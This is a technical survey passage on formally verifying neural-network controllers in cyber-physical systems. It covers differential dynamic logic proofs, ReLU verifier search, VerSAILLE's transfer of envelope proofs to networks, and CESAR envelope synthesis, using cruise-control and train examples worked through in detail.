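# Neural network verification and formal safety proofs for cyber-physical systems

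## Background: safety proofs for physical systems and for neural networks

In a cyber-physical system, software controls a physical process. Examples include cars with adaptive cruise control, aircraft with collision-avoidance software, and drug pumps. Engineers call the physical process the plant and describe it with differential equations, which give the rate at which each physical quantity changes. The software makes decisions in discrete steps while the plant changes continuously, so a model of the whole system has to include both kinds of change. Such a model is usually called a hybrid system. Researchers have built logics and proof tools that can establish that no run of the model ever reaches a dangerous state.

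A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers. Its behavior depends on many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the function does well on examples. Developers like networks as controllers partly because a network can store a complicated strategy in little memory. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose lookup table took over 2 GB, and a set of 45 networks totaling under 3 MB that could replace the table. A separate field, neural network verification, proves facts about what a trained network can output.

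A neural network control system consists of a plant and the network that controls it. Neither a proof about the physical system nor a proof about the network is enough by itself to show that the combined system is safe. Researchers have tried to guarantee its safety by reusing a proof about a simpler controller, by computing every state that the network and plant can reach together, by learning a mathematical certificate of safety, and by checking the network's actions while the system runs. These approaches all rely on knowing how to state that a control loop is safe, how to prove it, and what a network verifier can decide.

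### The control loop as a program

A digital controller repeatedly reads the sensors, picks an action (such as an acceleration), and holds it while the plant evolves for at most $T$ seconds. Proving this loop safe means proving that the state stays inside a set of safe states from every permitted starting state, for every choice the controller might make, and for any number of cycles. Simulation can't prove this because it samples finitely many runs from a continuum of starting states.

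Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for stating and proving such claims. Its models are hybrid programs, which look like ordinary programs except that a differential equation can appear as a statement. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) explains the operators informally, and the table below gives a way to read each one aloud. The arbitrary assignment comes from the variant of dL in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024).

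| Program | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| $x := e$ | "x becomes e" |
| $x := *$ | "x becomes any real number" |
| $?Q$ | "go on only if Q is true" (otherwise the run does not count) |
| $x' = f(x) \,\&\, Q$ | "x follows this differential equation for some length of time, while Q stays true" |
| $\alpha \cup \beta$ | "do α or do β" |
| $\alpha ; \beta$ | "do α, then β" |
| $\alpha^*$ | "repeat α any number of times, possibly zero" |

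Most safety claims about control loops then have one shape:

$$\text{init} \to [(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\ \text{safe}$$

The arrow means "implies", and the square brackets mean "after every run of". The whole formula means that if init is true now, then safe is true after every run of "control, then plant", repeated any number of times. The formula is valid if it is true in all states, whatever values the variables start with.

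The formula states only what holds after a run, but this is enough to guarantee safety at all times. In a hybrid program, the plant's differential equation may stop after any length of time, including zero, so every instant of every journey is the end of some run. If a collision happened halfway through a cycle, it would be the last state of a run that stopped there, and the formula would be false.

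The programs are also deliberately nondeterministic, for which Platzer gives two reasons. Nobody knows exactly what the rest of the world will do, and a looser description of the controller is often easier to prove things about, even where an engineer could know exactly what the controller will do. ctrl can be a control envelope, an abstract controller that permits a set of actions in each state, instead of a formula for the acceleration. A proof about the envelope covers every controller that takes only the actions it permits.

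### Invariants and runs of any length

How can a finite proof cover a loop that may run forever? It goes by induction, like a proof about all natural numbers. The engineer picks a condition $J$, the loop invariant, and proves three things:

1. init implies $J$.
2. If $J$ holds, it holds again after one run of ctrl followed by plant.
3. $J$ implies safe.

These obligations don't depend on the number of cycles, so the safety guarantee holds over an infinite time horizon. Teuber and colleagues point out that a cruise controller needs this, since its safety shouldn't depend on how long the drive is. Methods that compute reachable states step by step usually stop at a fixed time.

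The hard part is finding the invariant $J$. The safety condition itself rarely works, because it can be true now and false one cycle later. For example, a car one meter behind another and closing at 30 m/s still satisfies "the gap is positive", but it will crash. $J$ has to exclude states that are safe now but from which a violation is unavoidable.

Item 2 contains the differential equation. If the equation has a simple solution, one can substitute it and check the condition for every time $t$. Platzer calls this approach hopeless for "serious" differential equations, whose solutions no formula of real arithmetic can express. dL can also derive properties of the motion from the equations themselves, without solving them, an approach that *Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization* (Platzer and Tan, 2019) traces back to Poincaré. In the simplest form of a differential invariant, a quantity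 starts at or above zero and its derivative along the motion is never negative, so the quantity stays at or above zero. The derivative is computed directly from the right-hand side of the equation. Platzer and Tan add two more principles, differential cuts, which let a proof use facts already established about the motion, and differential ghosts, which add an artificial variable with its own equation to make a proof possible.

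### A car following another car

Teuber and colleagues use adaptive cruise control as their running example, and it is small enough to work through by hand. The front car drives at constant speed. Let $p$ be the gap between the cars and $w$ the closing speed, positive when the gap shrinks. The controller of the rear car sets an acceleration $a$ between $-B$ (full braking) and $A$ (full acceleration). The plant is

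$$c := 0;\ \ (p' = -w,\ \ w' = a,\ \ c' = 1\ \ \&\ \ c \le T)$$

where $c$ is a clock that forces the plant to hand control back within $T$ seconds.

When is it still possible to avoid a crash? At full braking the rear car needs $w/B$ seconds to shed its closing speed. Its average closing speed over that time is $w/2$, so it uses up $w^2/(2B)$ of the gap. The car can still stop in time if the gap is at least that large, which gives the invariant:

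$$2Bp \ge w^2$$

A square is never negative, so the invariant implies $p \ge 0$. A car exactly on the boundary stops with the bumpers just touching. Teuber and colleagues require a strictly positive gap, which one can get by using the strict version $2Bp > w^2$ throughout.

To check that an action preserves the invariant, write $h = 2Bp - w^2$ and differentiate along the motion:

$$h' = 2Bp' - 2ww' = -2Bw - 2wa = -2w(B + a)$$

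When the car brakes fully, $a = -B$, the derivative of $h$ is zero, so $h$ stays constant and the invariant holds for as long as the car brakes. Platzer uses the same kind of calculation to prove a bouncing ball safe, where the conserved quantity is in effect the ball's energy.

The calculation also works when no closed-form solution exists. Suppose the brakes' deceleration fluctuates unpredictably but never falls below $B$. We then can't write a formula for $p(t)$, but $B + a$ is never positive, so $h' \ge 0$ while the cars are closing, and the invariant holds until the closing speed reaches zero.

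What about actions other than full braking? If the controller holds $a$ for $T$ seconds, the gap becomes $p - wT - \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2$ and the closing speed becomes $w + aT$. The envelope permits the action if the invariant still holds at that point:

$$2B\left(p - wT - \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2\right) \ge (w + aT)^2$$

For example, with $B = 5$ m/s², $T = 1$ s, a closing speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 20 m, coasting ($a = 0$) leaves a gap of 10 m at 10 m/s. Both sides of the inequality then equal 100, so the envelope just permits coasting. Accelerating at 1 m/s² gives 95 on the left and 121 on the right, so the envelope forbids it. If the gap is 19 m instead, the envelope forbids even coasting, and the car has to brake at 0.41 m/s² or more.

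The test checks only the end of the cycle, but the invariant must hold throughout. With a gap of 0.2 m, a closing speed of 1 m/s, and braking at 2 m/s², the gap after one second is 0.2 m again and the cars are moving apart, so the test passes. But after half a second the gap was $-0.05$ m, which means the cars had collided. The formula for $h'$ shows that $h$ falls while the cars close and rises while they separate, so its lowest point lies inside the cycle only if the closing speed changes from positive to negative there. Teuber and colleagues therefore attach a side condition to their envelope. In the notation used here, it requires that the cars are still closing at time $T$, that they were already separating at the start, or that the chosen braking stops the car within the gap ($w^2 < 2|a|p$).

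With the side condition in place, every permitted action preserves the invariant, and the controller always has at least one permitted action, full braking. This completes item 2, and the car is safe for trips of any length. The envelope still leaves the controller many choices, so it can balance comfort, energy use and keeping pace. A tool can also derive a controller monitor from a proved envelope, which is a formula that identifies the permitted actions in a given state.

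KeYmaera X is the prover that implements dL. Trusting its proofs means trusting a core that Platzer says is under 2,000 lines of code, plus the external solvers (Mathematica or Z3) it calls for real arithmetic. Engineers have used it on obstacle avoidance for ground robots, on railway systems and on the airborne collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

### ReLU networks and open-loop queries

Verifiers handle ReLU networks best. A layer takes a vector $x$, computes $Wx + b$ with a fixed weight matrix $W$ and a fixed vector $b$, and applies the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, to each entry of the result. A neuron is active if its input is positive, so that the ReLU copies the input, and inactive if the ReLU outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network computes a single affine function, which is a linear map plus a constant. The network as a whole is therefore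 continuous and piecewise linear.

An open-loop property is a claim about only a network's inputs and outputs, not the plant it controls. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example for a network that steers a car in a crosswind. The network $N$ receives the current position reading $x_0$ and the previous one $x_1$. The property requires that $|N(x) + 2x_0 - x_1| < 1.25$ whenever both readings lie between $-3.25$ and $3.25$, with no terms for the wind or the road.

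To prove a property, a verifier searches for a violation. In an open-loop query, it checks whether any input in a given region produces an output with a given undesirable feature. If the answer is "satisfiable", the verifier returns such an input as a counterexample. If it is "unsatisfiable", no such input exists and the property is proved. The common format for these queries is VNN-LIB, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes as a subset of linear real arithmetic. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) gives the format a formal grammar, typing rules and a semantics.

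Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, have a two-neuron network that shows how the search works. The inputs are $x_1 \in [-1, 1]$ and $x_2 \in [0, 1]$, and the output is

$$y = -\text{ReLU}(2x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Swisa and Katz ask about outputs of $-0.5$ or less, for which the input $(0.3, 0.7)$ is a counterexample, with $y = -0.6$. Suppose instead that outputs of 0.5 or more are undesirable. Is there an input with $y \ge 0.5$?

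A fast approach is to propagate intervals through the network. The first neuron's input lies in $[-2, 2]$, so its output lies in $[0, 2]$. The second neuron's input lies in $[-2, 1]$, so its output lies in $[0, 1]$. So $y$ lies in $[-2, 1]$, which does not exclude 0.5. The bound is correct but loose, because the calculation treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently, when both depend on $x_1$. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) presents this as the general tradeoff of interval arithmetic, which gains speed by giving up precision.

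Splitting into cases gives the exact answer. If the first neuron is inactive, then $x_1 \le 0$, hence $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$. The bounds therefore show that the second neuron is also inactive, without a further split, and $y = 0$. If the first neuron is active, then $x_1 \ge 0$ and the second neuron can be either active or inactive, so the verifier splits again. If the second neuron is active, $y = -2x_1 + x_1 - x_2 = -x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 0. If it is inactive, $y = -2x_1$, which is also at most 0. None of the three cases contains an output of 0.5, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

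Most modern verifiers work this way, alternating case splits with bounds that prune the cases, as Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. This method is usually called branch-and-bound. The order of the splits matters a good deal. If the verifier had split on the second neuron of the toy network first, two cases would have been enough. If that neuron is inactive, $y = -\text{ReLU}(2x_1)$, which is at most 0 whether or not the first neuron is active. If the second neuron is active, then $x_1 \ge x_2 \ge 0$, so the first neuron is active too and $y = -x_1 - x_2$, again at most 0. Swisa and Katz trained a policy to choose the splits, which cut average verification time by 5.88% to 56.20% compared with the standard rules.

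A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe network as safe, and complete if it always reaches a correct verdict given enough time. A verifier that uses only interval bounds is sound but incomplete. Adding exhaustive splitting makes it both sound and complete, at least in exact arithmetic.

### How hard each side is

Both problems are hard in general, but not in the same way.

Whether a hybrid system can reach an unsafe state is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly in all cases. This is true even without differential equations. Assignments such as $x := x + 1$ and $x := x - 1$, tests such as $?x = 0$, choices and loops are enough to simulate a machine with two counters, and whether such a machine halts is a classic undecidable problem.

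Since there can be no algorithm, the next best thing is a proof calculus with no missing rules. Machine-checked proofs in two other theorem provers show that dL is sound, meaning that it proves only true formulas. dL is also complete in a relative sense. According to Platzer, every valid dL formula can be derived in the calculus from valid formulas about differential equations alone. *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems* (2012) proves the analogous theorem for distributed hybrid systems, which have further sources of undecidability.

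No such oracle exists as a program, but Platzer and Tan later proved that if an invariant is a formula of real arithmetic, as $2Bp \ge w^2$ is, dL can prove it whenever it is true and disprove it whenever it is false. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) states that an algorithm can find the proof of any true invariant of this kind. In theory, then, a safety proof of a valid formula can fail only because the invariant it needs is not expressible in real arithmetic. In practice it can also fail because the arithmetic takes too long. Real arithmetic is decidable, but the time required is in general doubly exponential in the number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists". A person who understands the design can often supply the invariant or lemma that the automation didn't find.

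Verifying ReLU networks against linear constraints is decidable because a network with $N$ neurons has at most $2^N$ activation patterns, and fixing a pattern reduces the problem to a linear program. But the problem is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect an algorithm that is fast on every instance. Katz and colleagues claimed NP-completeness in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, agreed with the claim but found gaps in its proof. Katz and colleagues had argued for membership in NP by guessing a violating input and running the network on it, without bounding the number of digits the input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern and solve the resulting linear program. They also show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

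Controllers with few inputs are easier to verify, but this advantage shrinks as the network gets deeper. The car's controller has only two inputs, the gap and the closing speed. A network with $d$ inputs and $k$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons has on the order of $n^{kd}$ linear pieces, so a verifier can check them all one by one. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that this brute-force method is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability. Teuber and colleagues trained one cruise controller with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and another with four. For the smaller network the formula gives, up to a constant factor, $64^4$ or about 17 million pieces, far below the $2^{128}$ conceivable activation patterns. For the larger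 one it gives about $3 \times 10^{14}$.

These are worst cases, and verifiers often do much better. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on 45 aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs each, which gives $2^{300}$ conceivable patterns per network. The solver proved one property on 41 of the networks and timed out on the other four. It needed about 37,000 splits per proved network on average, and splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often fixed all the rest. It still took more than two and a half hours per network.

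### Symbols with meaning and weights without

Every symbol in the car's proof has a physical meaning. $p$ is a distance, $B$ is a property of the brakes, and $w^2/(2B)$ is a stopping distance. People use these meanings to find the invariant, and the meanings also let them divide the proof into parts that make sense separately. A hidden neuron in a trained controller has no such meaning. Daggitt and colleagues describe a controlled system as three nested parts, with a network inside conventional software inside a world model. They call the network sub-symbolic, and it can't be divided by meaning the way the software and world model can.

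A neural network can be written in dL as a hybrid program, since a ReLU is a choice between two assignments, each guarded by a test. But dL's rule for choices splits one proof obligation into two, and the smaller cruise controller has 128 such choices. The proof would have to cover their combinations without intermediate invariants, because no one can tell what property an individual neuron is supposed to maintain. Teuber and colleagues consider reasoning at that scale far outside the intended use of dL's calculus.

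A network verifier is good at this sorting, but it does not model anything outside the network. It can establish that the output lies in some range for every gap and closing speed in some region. It cannot establish whether that range is safe, because its query does not include the brakes, the passage of time or the next cycle. For the car, the dL proof supplies the safety condition that the network's acceleration must lie inside the envelope for every $p$ and $w$ with $2Bp \ge w^2$. Deriving this condition required a model of the road, but the condition itself involves only the network's inputs and outputs.

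## The case for reusing a proof about an abstract controller

A proof about a control envelope covers every controller that takes only permitted actions, including any neural network that does so. Teuber et al. and Daggitt et al. therefore prove once that the physical system is safe with any controller that meets some condition, and then prove that a particular network meets it.

### Splitting the safety claim

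Daggitt and colleagues write a controlled system as $W(S(N))$, with the network $N$ inside the conventional software $S$ inside the world model $W$. $\Phi$ is the safety property that the whole system should have, for example that a car never leaves the road. The goal is to prove $\Phi(W(S(N)))$. Instead of attempting this directly, one looks for a condition $\psi$ on the network alone and proves

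$$\psi(N) \quad \wedge \quad \forall f.\ \psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi(W(S(f)))$$

Here $f$ stands for any function with the same input and output spaces as the network. The right half means that every such function that satisfies $\psi$ keeps the system safe. Since $N$ is one of these functions and satisfies $\psi$, the system with $N$ in it is safe.

In their example, a car steers in a crosswind, and the right half is simple enough to prove by hand. Let $p$ be the car's distance from the middle of the road, $v$ its sideways velocity and $u$ the wind speed. In each time step the wind changes by at most 1, and the car then moves by $v + u$. The sensor reports the new position with an error of at most 0.25, and the software adds the network's output to the velocity. The condition $\psi$ is the open-loop property from the background section, which requires $|N(x) + 2x_0 - x_1| < 1.25$ whenever the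 current reading $x_0$ and the previous reading $x_1$ both lie between $-3.25$ and $3.25$.

An invariant that works is $|p + v + u| < 2$, together with the last reading being in range. It holds if the car starts at rest in the middle of the road in still air. Suppose it holds now. The wind changes to $u'$, which differs from $u$ by at most 1, so the new position $p' = p + v + u'$ is less than 3 from the middle, and the new reading is within 3.25. Both readings are then in range and $\psi$ applies. After the network has acted, the sum in the invariant is

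$$p' + (v + N(x)) + u' = 2p' - p + N(x)$$

because $v + u' = p' - p$. Replacing the two positions by their sensor readings changes the right side by at most $2 \cdot 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75$, and $\psi$ bounds what remains by 1.25. The sum is again below 2, so the invariant holds after every cycle. The car stays within 3 units of the middle forever, even if the wind keeps growing. The proof uses no fact about the network except $\psi$.

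Each half can go to a suitable tool, the right half to a theorem prover and the left half to a network verifier. Daggitt and colleagues say that $\psi$ can belong to any logic that some network verifier supports. This requirement is hard to meet for the cruise controller, because its condition contains squares and standard verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues had to write a new verification algorithm, Mosaic, for such conditions.

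### Deriving the condition from an envelope

In the crosswind example, somebody had to find $\psi$ by thinking about the proof. VerSAILLE, which Teuber and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, derives $\psi$ mechanically from an envelope that already has a proof. They ask whether a system keeps its safety guarantee when a network replaces the envelope.

The argument starts from a proved formula of the usual form, $\text{init} \to [(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\ \text{safe}$, with its loop invariant $J$. In the cruise controller's model, ctrl gives the car three options. It may always brake fully, it may coast if doing so for one cycle preserves the invariant, or it may choose any acceleration between $-B$ and $A$ that passes the end-of-cycle test and the side condition described earlier.

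This envelope is a program, but a network verifier needs a formula about numbers. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, showed how to turn one into the other. Their method gives each variable two names, $x$ for its value before the controller acts and $x^+$ for its value afterwards. It then asks whether some run of the envelope leads from the old values to the new ones. dL has an operator for this, $\langle\alpha\rangle\,Q$, which means that $Q$ holds after at least one run of $\alpha$. The question is therefore for which pairs of values the following formula is true:

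$$\langle \text{ctrl} \rangle\ (x = x^+)$$

ModelPlex answers it by removing the programs one operator at a time, using dL's own axioms. For the acceleration $a$ the steps are:

- $\langle a := -B\rangle\,(a = a^+)$ becomes $a^+ = -B$.
- $\langle a := *;\ ?C(a)\rangle\,(a = a^+)$ becomes $C(a^+)$, since some value of $a$ both passes the test and equals $a^+$ exactly when $a^+$ passes the test.
- $\langle \alpha \cup \beta\rangle\,Q$ becomes "$\langle\alpha\rangle\,Q$ or $\langle\beta\rangle\,Q$".

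For the cruise controller, the result is a formula $M$, called the controller monitor. $M$ requires the new acceleration to be $-B$, to be 0 when the coasting condition holds, or to lie between $-B$ and $A$ and pass the general test. It also requires the gap and the closing speed to be the same before and after the controller runs, because the computation itself doesn't move the car. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) has a smaller example, a car that sets its velocity directly and must keep its position positive. Its monitor is $p^+ = p \,\wedge\, p + Tv^+ > 0 \,\wedge\, t^+ = 0$. The controller must leave the position unchanged, choose a velocity that keeps the position positive after $T$ seconds, and reset the clock.

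No program or differential equation remains in $M$. ModelPlex also produces a proof that the monitor is correct, meaning that whenever $M$ is true, the envelope could have made that change. A formula about one cycle is enough even though the system runs forever, because ModelPlex can reduce a question about a loop to one about its body. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes how this reduction works. Mitsch and Platzer designed these monitors to check controllers while they run. VerSAILLE uses the same formula before deployment to check whether the network could ever violate it.

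### The network as a hybrid program

A safety theorem in dL has to be about a hybrid program, so Teuber and colleagues need a program that behaves exactly like the network. They call it the network's nondeterministic mirror:

$$x^+ := *;\ \ ?\kappa_N;\ \ x := x^+$$

The formula $\kappa_N$ is true exactly when $x^+$ is the network's output for the current inputs. The mirror program guesses an output, discards the run if the guess is wrong, and stores the guess otherwise, so it computes the same function as the network.

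Such a formula always exists. For a ReLU network, it lists the two cases of every neuron and joins them with the affine maps between the layers. The formula would be very long, but nobody has to write it down or load it into KeYmaera X, because the theorem requires only that it exists and the verifier works on the network itself.

The verifier then receives the query

$$J \wedge \neg M$$

The query is a search for a state in which the invariant holds but the network's action violates the monitor. It leaves out states where $J$ is false, such as those where the cars have already collided, because the proof of the envelope does not cover them. In the decomposition, $\psi(f)$ is the claim that $f$ satisfies $M$ in every state where $J$ holds.

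A network trained only on a limited range of inputs may do anything outside it, so Teuber and colleagues also let the engineer restrict the query to a range. For the cruise controller, they used gaps up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200 in either direction. In the model, a test after the plant discards any run that leaves the range. The guarantee therefore covers a drive only while it stays within the range.

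### Why "unsatisfiable" carries the proof over

The soundness theorem of VerSAILLE is as follows. Suppose the envelope's safety formula is valid, with invariant $J$ and a correct monitor $M$. If a sound verifier answers "unsatisfiable" to the query $J \wedge \neg M$ on the network $N$, then

$$\text{init} \to [(\text{mirror}_N;\ \text{plant})^*]\ \text{safe}$$

is also valid.

The proof is an induction on the number of control cycles. $J$ holds at the start because init implies $J$, and the system is safe there because $J$ implies safe. Now suppose that $J$ holds after $n$ cycles. The network reads the state and outputs an action. The verifier has shown that no state satisfying $J$ leads to an action that violates $M$, so this action satisfies $M$. Because the monitor is correct, the envelope could have taken the same action in the same state. The plant can then reach only states that it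 could also have reached under the envelope. The envelope's proof shows that $J$ holds in all of those states, so $J$ holds after $n + 1$ cycles and the system is still safe.

The induction shows that each run of the system with the network is also a run of the system with the envelope, without analyzing the differential equation again. Logicians say that one program refines another if the second can do everything the first can. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of a safety model for self-driving cars, uses the same relation to transfer safety proofs between hybrid programs. VerSAILLE requires the relation to hold only inside $J$, and its general version also allows any other formula that covers all states the envelope's system can reach from init.

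The theorem requires the verifier to be sound but not complete. A false alarm from an incomplete verifier leaves the engineer without a proof, but it never causes an unsafe system to be certified.

The theorem covers feed-forward networks with a wide range of activation functions, which Teuber and colleagues call piecewise Noetherian. Each piece of such a function is built from smooth functions whose derivatives are polynomials in those same functions. The sigmoid $\sigma$ qualifies because its derivative is $\sigma(1 - \sigma)$, and tanh, GELU and softmax qualify too. If the pieces are polynomials, the verification problem is decidable. Mosaic requires linear pieces, and its implementation handles only ReLU networks.

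### One state of the cruise controller

Teuber and colleagues ran their cruise-control experiments with $A = B = 100$ and a control cycle of $T = 0.1$. Read in meters and seconds, that is braking at ten times the acceleration of gravity, so these are benchmark values, not those of a real car. Take a gap of $p = 5$ m and a closing speed of $w = 25$ m/s. The stopping distance is

$$\frac{w^2}{2B} = \frac{625}{200} = 3.125 \text{ m}$$

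This is less than the gap, so $J$ holds and the query includes this state. Which actions does the monitor permit? If the car brakes at $b$ for one cycle, the gap becomes $5 - 2.5 + 0.005b$ and the closing speed becomes $25 - 0.1b$. The gap must still exceed the stopping distance:

$$2.5 + 0.005b > \frac{(25 - 0.1b)^2}{200}$$

Multiplying out gives $b^2 - 600b + 12500 < 0$, so $b$ must be larger than $300 - \sqrt{77500} \approx 21.6$. Even at full braking, the cars are still getting closer at the end of the cycle, so the side condition also holds.

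| Braking (m/s²) | Gap after 0.1 s (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (coasting) | 2.50 | 25.0 | 3.125 | violated |
| 20 | 2.60 | 23.0 | 2.645 | violated |
| 22 | 2.61 | 22.8 | 2.599 | satisfied |
| 50 | 2.75 | 20.0 | 2.000 | satisfied |
| 100 | 3.00 | 15.0 | 1.125 | satisfied |

A network that brakes at 20 in this state fails the query, although the car has not collided by the end of that cycle. The failure is real, because even if the car brakes fully from then on, it hits the front car at $\sqrt{23^2 - 2 \cdot 100 \cdot 2.6} = 3$ m/s. If the network coasts for that cycle and then brakes fully, the car hits the front car at about 11 m/s.

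Teuber and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in the larger cruise-control network they had trained. It occurred near this state, at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, and the simulated drive ended in a crash. About 3% of the network's inputs led to unsafe actions.

### What the reuse gains

When a network fails the query, its developers can retrain it without changing the system proof, because neither $J$ nor $M$ depends on the weights. Teuber and colleagues retrained the faulty cruise controller, starting about 13% of the runs inside the regions where the verifier had found counterexamples, and repeated this once. The verifier then proved the new network safe for all gaps and speeds in the range except in a small region with gaps under 0.08 and relative speeds from 2 (closing) to 0.1 (separating). An emergency brake can take over there. Full braking always satisfies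 the monitor, so the network and the brake together satisfy $\psi$ everywhere in the range.

Researchers can also apply published proofs to networks. Teuber and colleagues used an existing dL proof about the collision-avoidance system ACAS X to check networks that others had trained. For another experiment, on steering an airship in changing wind, they adapted a published model from the theory of hybrid games. Their network performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail.

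The method assumes that the network takes the model's variables as inputs. The monitor for the cruise controller is a relation between the gap, the closing speed and the acceleration, so a verifier can check it on a network whose inputs are the gap and the closing speed. If the network receives camera images instead, the verifier can't check $J \wedge \neg M$ without a formula that relates images to gaps and closing speeds. A separate objection, from Daggitt and colleagues, is that Teuber and colleagues connected the verifier's answer to the KeYmaera X proof with a pen-and-paper argument that no machine has checked.

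### Where the envelope comes from

The method also needs an envelope and an invariant to start with, and these are hard to find. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, say that engineers are good at describing the shape of a model and listing the possible actions, but that finding the exact conditions under which each action is safe takes insight and creativity. Most first designs are wrong. The CESAR algorithm fills in the safety conditions automatically.

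One of its test problems is a train that must stop before a point $e$ on the track. The train is at position $p$ with speed $v$, and at least once every $T$ seconds its controller can set it to accelerate at $A$ or brake at $B$. The engineer supplies the two actions, the differential equations and the safety condition $e - p > 0$, but leaves blank the invariant, the condition for accelerating and the condition for braking.

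CESAR treats the problem as a game between the controller, which picks the actions, and the environment, which decides how long each cycle lasts and when the game ends. The best possible invariant is the set of all states from which the controller can win forever:

$$I = [((\text{accelerate} \cap \text{brake});\ \text{plant})^*]\ \text{safe}$$

The symbol $\cap$ marks a choice made by the controller. No strategy guarantees safety from a state outside the invariant $I$, so no larger invariant is possible. An action is safe to permit if one cycle of it always ends inside $I$.

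This solves the problem in principle, but a controller can't evaluate a formula that contains a game with unlimited rounds. CESAR therefore makes the game easier to solve by limiting the controller's options. In the simplest version the controller must pick one action and keep it forever. For the train, that action is braking. Repeated cycles of braking produce the same motion as braking without interruption, so the loop disappears, and the rest is a calculation:

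$$e - p > \frac{v^2}{2B}$$

This condition must still hold after the controller accelerates for one cycle, so it may accelerate only if $e - p > vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + (v + AT)^2/(2B)$. Braking needs no condition. Removing some of the controller's options can only shrink the set of states from which it wins, so the result is always safe, though not always the best possible.

Some systems need the controller to change its action partway through. Kabra and colleagues describe a robot that can move only left or down, at a fixed speed, in a corridor with a bend. In the upper part of the corridor, it has to go left first and turn down at the bend. CESAR finds this strategy by allowing the controller one switch before it settles on an action. It also finds that the strategy works only if the robot travels less than the corridor's width in one control cycle, since otherwise the robot could miss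 the turn. In another example, a power station has to switch twice.

CESAR solved all eight benchmark problems, in 14 to 49 seconds each, and KeYmaera X confirmed every solution. Six of the envelopes were optimal, meaning that no other envelope has a larger invariant or, with the same invariant, permits more control actions. Kabra and colleagues worked out the optimality tests by hand. The two envelopes without an optimality result are for systems whose differential equations have no usable solution. CESAR had to approximate for one of these, a parachutist who must stay below a maximum speed.

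These are small systems, and the benchmark set is Kabra and colleagues' own. The step that turns a game into plain arithmetic takes doubly exponential time, which they say limits what CESAR can handle. One problem ran for more than 20 minutes, but took 26 seconds once they simplified the formulas between steps. So the reply to the objection about missing envelopes holds for systems with a handful of variables. For larger ones, the engineer still depends on the literature or their own insight.

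### Envelopes that reject safe networks

The right half of the decomposition is the implication that a network satisfying $\psi$ is safe. A network that violates $\psi$ may also be safe. If the envelope is stricter than necessary, the query fails for networks that would never cause an accident.

CESAR's two-action format would have this effect on a cruise controller. Suppose the controller's envelope allowed only full acceleration and full braking, like the train's. With a gap of 5 m and a closing speed of 25 m/s, full acceleration is unsafe, so the only permitted action is braking at exactly 100. A network that brakes at 50 would fail the query, although the table above shows that it keeps 2.75 m of gap and needs only 2 m. Such an envelope can be optimal for its list of actions and still be useless for a network that can output any value in between.

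The repair is to keep the invariant and recompute the conditions. Kabra and colleagues prove that every invariant of this kind has its own set of conditions, which permit an action if one cycle of it preserves the invariant. Applying this rule to every acceleration between $-B$ and $A$ leads to the general test in Teuber and colleagues' envelope. If the invariant is the largest possible and the conditions are exact, then taking an action in a state where the conditions reject it can lead to a state from which no controller can guarantee safety, as braking at 20 does in the example.

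This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the query covers every state in $J$, including states the network would never reach. If a cautious cruise controller never lets the gap shrink to 8 cm, its behavior at that distance doesn't affect safety, but a bad action there still makes the query satisfiable. An engineer can exclude such states by choosing a smaller invariant, such as one that requires a spare meter beyond the stopping distance. Full braking preserves this invariant too, but the network must then keep the spare meter at all times, so it has fewer states to handle and fewer permitted actions in each.

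Neither choice is better for all networks. A permissive envelope suits a network that acts boldly and behaves well everywhere, while a strict one suits a cautious network trained only on comfortable distances. A network that fails with every envelope its developers can think of may still be safe in operation. To find out, they have to determine which states the plant can reach under this network's control, which requires analyzing the network and the plant together.

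## The case for computing the reachable states of the whole loop

Closed-loop analysis computes which states the plant can reach when a particular network controls it. The engineer supplies the plant's differential equations, the network, the length of a control cycle, a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. A program then runs the analysis, so nobody has to find an envelope or an invariant, or guide a proof. Even Daggitt and colleagues, who prefer to split the proof in two, grant that this kind of analysis automatically gives guarantees about the entire system.

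The analysis also checks the network only on states the loop can reach, so a cautious cruise controller can pass even if it would act badly at following distances that never occur. The same computation can show that a system reaches a goal, for example that a robot arrives at its target within six seconds, which doesn't follow from a proof that every permitted action is safe.

### One control cycle

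*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) gives an early version of the procedure. Let $X_k$ be a set that contains every state the system could be in at the start of cycle $k$.

1. Compute a set $U_k$ that contains the network's output for every state in $X_k$.
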